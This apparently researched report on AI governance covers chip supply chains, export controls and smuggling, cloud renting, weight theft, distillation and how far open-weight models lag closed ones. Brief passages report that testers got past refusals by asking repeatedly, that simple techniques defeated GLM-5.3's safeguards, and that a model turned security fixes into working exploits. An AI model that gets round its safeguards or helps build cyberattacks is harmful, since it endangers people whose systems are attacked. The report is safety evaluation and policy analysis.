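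## Does advanced AI depend on anything as scarce as fissile material?

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. None of their ingredients is as hard to get as uranium-235, since chips are mostly silicon, which industry refines from quartz. But few companies can make them, and one step in the process depends on machines that only one company sells.

### From a design to a data centre

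An AI chip begins as a design, which a factory prints onto a disc of silicon with light, layer by layer. The finished chip goes into a package with fast memory. Other firms build the chips into servers, and a data-centre operator connects thousands of servers to each other and to a large electricity supply.

| Step | Who leads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% of data-centre graphics chips in the early 2020s |
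| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced contract work in 2020 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% together in 2025, with SK Hynix over half |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | About 60% together in 2025 |
| Electricity | Nobody | China generates over twice as much as the United States |

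The Nvidia and TSMC figures come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia's share of all AI chips has probably fallen since then, because Google and Amazon now design their own. But TSMC makes most of those chips too, so fabrication is a tighter bottleneck than design.

Lithography, the printing step, is the tightest of all. The smallest feature a machine can print in one pass is roughly:

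feature size ≈ k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens system gathers. The factor k depends on the factory's skill and is about 0.3 at best. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light with an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

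Getting past this physical limit took decades of industrial development and billions of dollars. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. To produce the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.

A factory can get around the limit, though, by printing one layer in several passes on an older machine, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made fairly advanced chips this way. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error, so the factory makes fewer good chips for its money. Bomb-makers have no equivalent option, because no quantity of natural uranium will explode.

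### Why compute looks controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their colleagues, is still the best-known case for controlling AI through its chips. It argues that compute has four useful properties.

- It is detectable. The kind of data centre that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and there were only about 140 data centres of that size in the world in 2023.
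- It is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. Two people also can't use the same processing power at once, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and look up how fast each model runs.
- Its supply is concentrated, so a rule that binds a few companies affects everyone.

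They add that AI chips are easy to separate from the rest of the chip industry. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a government could regulate those without regulating the chips in phones and laptops.

The claim about detection has held up well. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate, from outside China, that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing. That is slightly more than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge used in their peak month. However, satellite images can't show what the chips are computing or who is renting them.

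The paper also concedes that control will weaken over time. Somebody might link thousands of gaming chips together, with some loss of performance. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 did. If a model of that size were dangerous, watching the big data centres wouldn't help.

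### Chips and enriched uranium compared

An appendix to the same paper compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both need expensive equipment, both have civil and harmful uses, and governments could monitor both. The comparison is slightly loose, as the paper notes, because chips do the processing rather than being processed, as uranium is. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

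| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden shipment | Weakly radioactive, so detectors sometimes help | Not radioactive, and looks like other electronics |
| Ordinary buyers | Power companies and a few research reactors | Companies in almost every industry |
| How much matters | A threshold of roughly 25 kg | No threshold |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years |
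| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list | A single company at some steps |
| What it produces | One bomb for each batch | A model that anyone with the file can copy |

AI chips have fewer suppliers than uranium, which makes them easier to control, but they are harder to control in most other respects. The most serious problem may be ordinary demand. A country that orders centrifuge parts has to explain why, but companies buy millions of AI chips for advertising, office software or drug research, and a smuggler's order looks much like theirs.

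The lack of a threshold changes what a shortage does. Someone with half the uranium for a bomb has no bomb, while someone with half the chips can still train the same model in about twice the time. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that American rules once used to mark out the largest models. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes that it spends 30% of its time on useful work:

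chip-hours = 10^26 / (990 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 94 million

With 100,000 H100s, the run takes 39 days. With 10,000 it takes 13 months, and with 1,000 it takes nearly 11 years, by which time the model would be long out of date. Denying a country chips therefore delays or weakens its models, and how much that matters depends on how quickly everyone else is advancing.

The short useful life of chips partly helps those trying to restrict access to them. Stolen bomb uranium will be just as dangerous in 50 years, but a stockpile of smuggled chips loses most of its value within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones.

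### What it costs, and who pays

At the paper's assumed price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $520 million. The paper says only that a run of this size would cost at least $100 million. That figure is closer to the cost its assumptions imply for GPT-4, which it estimates used a fifth as much compute.

Companies seldom publish what their leading models cost, so no reliable figure exists for the models of late 2026. In 2024 Amodei said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and that he expected training runs costing $10 billion or more between 2025 and 2027. A $1 billion run costs about a fortieth of what the Manhattan Project did in today's money.

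That comparison understates the cost of AI, because it includes the rent on the chips but not the cost of building the data centre. Industry estimates for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, including its chips, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion, which is roughly what the Manhattan Project cost. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft announced plans to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centres and chips. At that rate, the four companies together would spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's total cost every three to four weeks.

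In the 1940s, only governments would pay for an atomic bomb, because nobody else had a use for one. AI has paying customers, and investors who expect many more, so companies can raise sums that once only a wartime government could. The industrial barrier to advanced AI is at least as high as the barrier to the first atomic bombs, but it restricts the technology to a few large companies rather than to states, and most states have no leading AI developer to regulate.

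Private companies might not always be able to afford to train leading AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a projection that, if past trends continued, training one such system would cost about 2.2% of US GDP in 2032, similar to the Apollo programme's cost in a typical year. Few companies could pay that without a government's help. But such trends tend to end when the costs become unaffordable, so the projection is better evidence of how fast costs were growing than of what a model will cost in 2032.

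Private ownership also affects enforcement. A government that wants to restrict AI chip sales relies on the chipmaker to know who is buying, but the chipmaker earns more by selling more chips.

### Chip controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what followed as a gradual expansion "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce that system, and in December it went further and allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100.

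Restricted chips have reached China throughout this period. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave two reasons why smuggling is fairly easy when Tavenner (2026) interviewed him for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, out of reach of American police. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it, before it reaches its user.

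Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Estimates like this start from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed and then guess at the rest. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether half of the smuggling is hidden or 90% of it.

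Trade records give partial evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs offices also make mistakes and classify goods differently. Far fewer chips appear by name in public documents. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months, and identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Kondi says these figures almost certainly understate the total, which seems right because careful smugglers would avoid naming the chips in their paperwork.

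### The missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but it didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

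The first audit left 37% of the stock unaccounted for, by the accounting method nuclear inspectors use. Chips should be easier to audit than plutonium because they can be counted individually. But the IAEA has seals, cameras and regular access, while Nvidia was checking on one of its own large customers after the sale. The quantity was large enough to matter. If the 50,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete the training run in the earlier example in about 11 weeks.

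The government was also slow to act. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. Democrats in Congress are asking whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, but the Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

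On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. They allege that Shao, acting on Megaspeed's behalf, paid for servers containing Nvidia chips and helped ship them to China (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The charges extend a March case over about $2.5 billion worth of servers. One defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and a broker signed a plea agreement in September. No court has yet tested the allegations about Megaspeed.

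Radioactivity makes fissile material easier to detect, and a way to check where chips are could partly substitute for it. CSET researchers compared several methods and found only two good enough, which were sending inspectors and timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Guangzhou takes at least 17 milliseconds, whatever the chip's owner does to the network. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

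In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing-based location checks always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. These checks still have serious limitations, and a chip won't respond if its owner keeps it offline. But investigators would at least know where to look when a chip didn't respond. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check.

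### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was based in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article, puts the computing power China rents abroad at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

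The argument that compute is excludable has a weakness. Chip owners can shut people out, but they may be willing to rent access to customers who never touch the hardware. In contrast, no country can enrich uranium for a bomb by renting centrifuges remotely.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this loophole. The rule took effect on 19 November and added two main licence requirements. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from the second requirement.

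The rule defines "a lot" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

Over three months, 760 H100s could do less than a tenth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but a single data centre under the limit is too small to train a leading model. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large job between sites.

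It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers, and Megaspeed's suppliers either didn't know enough or didn't act on what they knew.

### The dispute over Dutch machines

Controls on chips would achieve much less if China could make equally good ones, so the United States has also tried to keep China from getting the machines needed to make them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most important ones. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In 2023 the Dutch government also began requiring export licences for the better deep-ultraviolet machines, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to some older models.

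American and Dutch interests diverge on what to do about the rest. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers, including ASML, in the previous year, and it called for much wider bans. American officials have also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines it has already sold, which need regular maintenance. The Dutch government says it makes its own security decisions, and ASML has warned that pushing too hard will lead China to build its own machines.

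China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen, whose staff included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A year earlier, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Even if the project succeeds in 2030, China will still be a long way from having dozens of machines that run reliably every day. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed nuclear programmes, and such knowledge probably matters at least as much here.

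For now, Huawei designs China's best AI chips and depends on factories without EUV machines. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes far fewer of them. They expect big improvements by 2030 but think the export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up. The site at Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye put its computing capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but lacks good chips.

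### Do controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls point to that gap. Critics, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to develop faster, and that China would have remained dependent on American chips if it could have kept buying them.

The market figures give the critics limited support. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Chinese chipmakers had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had dropped to 55% from about 95% in 2022. A company barred from selling its best products will lose market share even if its rivals don't improve, so these figures are weak evidence of how good the Chinese chips are. China was also spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022.

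Events since the United States relaxed the controls are more informative. EconoTimes has reported US approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November 2026. Part of the reason is that the Chinese government discourages its companies from relying on American chips. If China won't take the chips when it can get them, selling more is unlikely to keep it dependent. The critics could fairly answer that Beijing adopted this policy because of the controls, in which case relaxing them now won't undo the damage.

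Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, compares two American policies. In one, the United States lets Chinese firms rent computing through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and renting and stops selling the H200. For each policy, the analysis estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

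| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

In both columns the strict policy leaves a bigger gap. The critics are right only if strict controls are what makes Chinese production grow quickly. In that case, the United States would end up in the bottom right of the table instead of the top left, and the gap would be about fivefold in either case. So on these estimates the strict policy does no worse by 2030 even if the critics are right about its side effects, and much better if they are wrong. The critics' case is stronger over a longer period, because a China with its own supply chain would be permanently beyond the reach of American controls. The estimates are also only scenarios, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome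 is a muddle between the two policies.

China is far behind the United States in chips but has so far stayed close in AI models. US senators cited estimates in November 2026 that China's best models were six to nine months behind America's, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and most countries have never built one. Chinese developers have kept up partly by using their chips efficiently and partly by learning from American models, which hardware controls do not prevent.

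Whether a lead of some months is worth the trouble depends on how the leader uses it. Some supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, argue that American companies can slow down and work on safety only if Chinese companies slow down too. On that view, even a modest lead is valuable. If American companies race ahead instead, the benefit of the delay is much less clear, because China would reach the same abilities within a year.

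## Once an AI model is trained, can it be kept from spreading?

A developer pays to train an AI model once, and anyone who gets the finished file of weights can copy it. Even very large models take up little space. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. Developers often compress each weight to about half a byte before running a model, which would give:

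2.8 trillion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 1.5 terabytes

A trained AI model can be stored as a file on a pocket-sized drive. Other developers can also reproduce its abilities without the file, by imitating the model or working out how to build an equally capable one.

### Open release

Most models that have spread did so because their developers published the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users want published weights so they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not changing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and an app that diagnoses diseases in cassava plants without a phone signal. Mozilla, which campaigns for open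 software, also reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. AI therefore does badly on the test of whether states want to restrict it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies that other people run. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks that AISI's testers gave it, but they got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

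Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the release, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The study was published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

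### Theft

A company that keeps its weights private has to protect a file that its own servers use all day. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted the weights on a public forum. A year later, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither model was among the world's best, and there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing one that was.

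*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. It describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. Nevo and his colleagues thought companies would need years and government help to reach that level.

A large model is somewhat easier to protect because it takes longer to copy over a network. If the servers that hold a 1.5-terabyte model can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days, to copy all of it. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025, but they don't stop an employee who can plug in a drive and copy the file directly.

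### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model, which means training a new model to imitate it, using only its answers to many questions. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but the developer skips much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained a far smaller model from Alibaba on answers from its own R1. The Alibaba model has 32 billion weights, few enough to run on one gaming graphics card. In data collected by the research group Epoch AI, the retrained model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version.

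Distilling a rival's model takes more effort, because the rival can close the accounts that send the questions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some American companies also hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly because it is useful for training other models.

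In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. No law specifically forbids distillation, though OpenAI and Anthropic ban customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official called it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

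Outsiders can't settle whether large-scale distillation has sped up Chinese progress. scaling01 tried to date the acceleration and found that Chinese scores on one popular index had risen faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but Chinese labs could also be gaining because catching up is easier than leading. scaling01 also has little confidence in the estimate.

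Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is hard to stop because AI companies sell those answers. A centrifuge maker could refuse suspicious customers and still have a business, but an AI company wants as many people as possible to ask its model questions, and it can't control what they do with the answers.

### Independent rediscovery

Rivals also reproduce one another's discoveries. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, and published an account of how it had trained the model.

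Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, in July 2024, about 16 months later. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Each catch-up took about half as long as the one before. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the researchers chose different tests for each era.

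Followers know that a technology can be built, which the leader did not know when it started. The Soviet Union knew this about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, but it still had to build plants to produce the fissile material. An AI developer that already has enough chips can start training at once.

### Better algorithms

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls even if chips don't improve, because researchers find ways to use less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

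Take the training run from the previous section, which needed 10^26 operations and would have cost about $520 million. If the trend continues, the cost of an equally good model after t months is:

cost = $520 million × 2^(−t/8)

| | If the cost halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | $19 million | $65 million | $158 million |
| After four years | $0.7 million | $8 million | $48 million |

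After four years at the middle rate, 1,000 H100 chips could do in two months what would have taken them nearly 11 years at the start. A legal limit on the number of chips would therefore have to fall every year to keep blocking the same ability.

Real models have followed this pattern. According to data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released that January, with just over a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's general index of ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Some of the improvement may have come from distillation rather than better algorithms.

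The eight-month figure may not apply to small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the largest efficiency gains since 2012 appear only at large scale, so progress for small models has been much slower. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that whoever has the most chips can use the same efficiency improvements to build a stronger model. An ability that was dangerous two years ago spreads to other developers, but the leader usually has a better model by then.

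### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first matched it. Epoch AI did this in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, and found an average lag of three months since January 2023. When it repeated this for January to May 2026, the lag had grown to four months.

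Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI found it about as good at hacking as closed models 4 to 7 months older. Open models from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI judged it similar to a February 2026 model at hacking and to a December 2025 model overall, but significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Four months later, Barry measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

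*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
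| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference is statistical. Epoch gets a lag of four months by counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher outright.

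The choice of test matters more. On tests with private questions, open models in mid-2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and developers of open models seem to do so more. The gap on private tests could be a little overstated, because testers often run open models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is.

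Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails American models vary widely with the test used. The day after its announcement, scaling01 compared it with American models and found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards short programming jobs and office work. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and on Epoch's test of research-level mathematics it did worse than an American model seven months older.

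All these figures describe the past, and estimating how long today's best closed model will stay ahead requires a forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it about nine months after the announcement if the fastest Chinese companies kept up their pace, or eleven months after if China as a whole stayed on trend. Chinese models may have caught up sooner. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 considered Fable 5 about as good as Mythos Preview. But Raschka and scaling01 used different indexes, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

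Extrapolating the trend is risky. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a straight line to open models' lag behind closed ones on one popular index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure on 3 December was 93 days.

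### What it takes to run a large model

A file of weights is useless without chips to run it. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that a top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run a model with up to about 40 billion weights. Such models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was shortest on an index of standard tests and longest on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

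Kimi K3 is too big for that card. Just holding its 1.5 terabytes would fill the memory of about 47 of them, or 19 H100s, and running it would take more. That rules out most hobbyists but few organisations. At the $5.60 per chip-hour assumed in the previous section's training example, 19 H100s cost just over $100 an hour to rent, and many companies sell access to open models by the request.

AISI's tests suggest how little an attacker might pay. One test simulates breaking into a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open models, it cost $46 using GLM-5.2 and $1.19 using DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither finished the job. Nobody was defending the simulated network.

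Running thousands of copies of a model at once takes far more hardware than running one. A government with a million chips can get much more out of the same model than a gang with twenty, so chip controls still limit how much anyone can use a model that has already spread.

### Models that stay inside the company

Comparisons of released models also miss models that the leading companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations could use it. A model of the same class went on general sale in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training and that release, compared with 218 days for GPT-4.

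Adding 114 days to Raschka's 93 gives a lag of nearly seven months between a closed model's existence and that of an equally good open one. The sum is rough because open developers also take time to release what they have trained. If companies are withholding more, as scaling01 suspects, the delay is probably growing.

Anthropic used the head start to give Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, and they found more than 10,000 security flaws before comparable open models appeared. Fasano and colleagues think the first such model was GLM-5.3, five months after the announcement. AISI similarly treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The head start helps much less where no defence exists, or where defenders can't install the fixes in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks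 on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

### The attempt to control encryption

Governments have tried before to keep a useful piece of software from crossing borders. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weakened versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values:

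2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

Keys of 40 bits were too short to be secure. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying possible keys in turn on computers at his and neighbouring institutions. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke another in three and a half hours.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon circulating in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. The rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from paper. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The U.S. government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

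The weakened versions caused security problems for years afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

A leading AI model is in some ways easier to control than the encryption program PGP, which was already public when the government acted, ran on any home computer and fitted in a book. Kimi K3's weights, printed at a thousand numbers to the page, would fill 2.8 billion pages. Few organisations can train such a model, and a company that has never released its weights can keep them physically secure. Once the weights are public, though, export law cannot stop them from spreading any more than it could stop PGP.

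### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary one.

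The withdrawal worked because Anthropic held the only copies and could switch off access. The government had no such option with GLM-5.2, because anyone could download its weights. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported this on 18 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. Washington's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models either (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

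American policy has therefore been strictest with the companies that are easiest to control. That makes some sense, since the strongest models are the most dangerous and are still closed. But a long withdrawal of closed models would mostly give open ones time to catch up.

### Cheap models in attackers' hands

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

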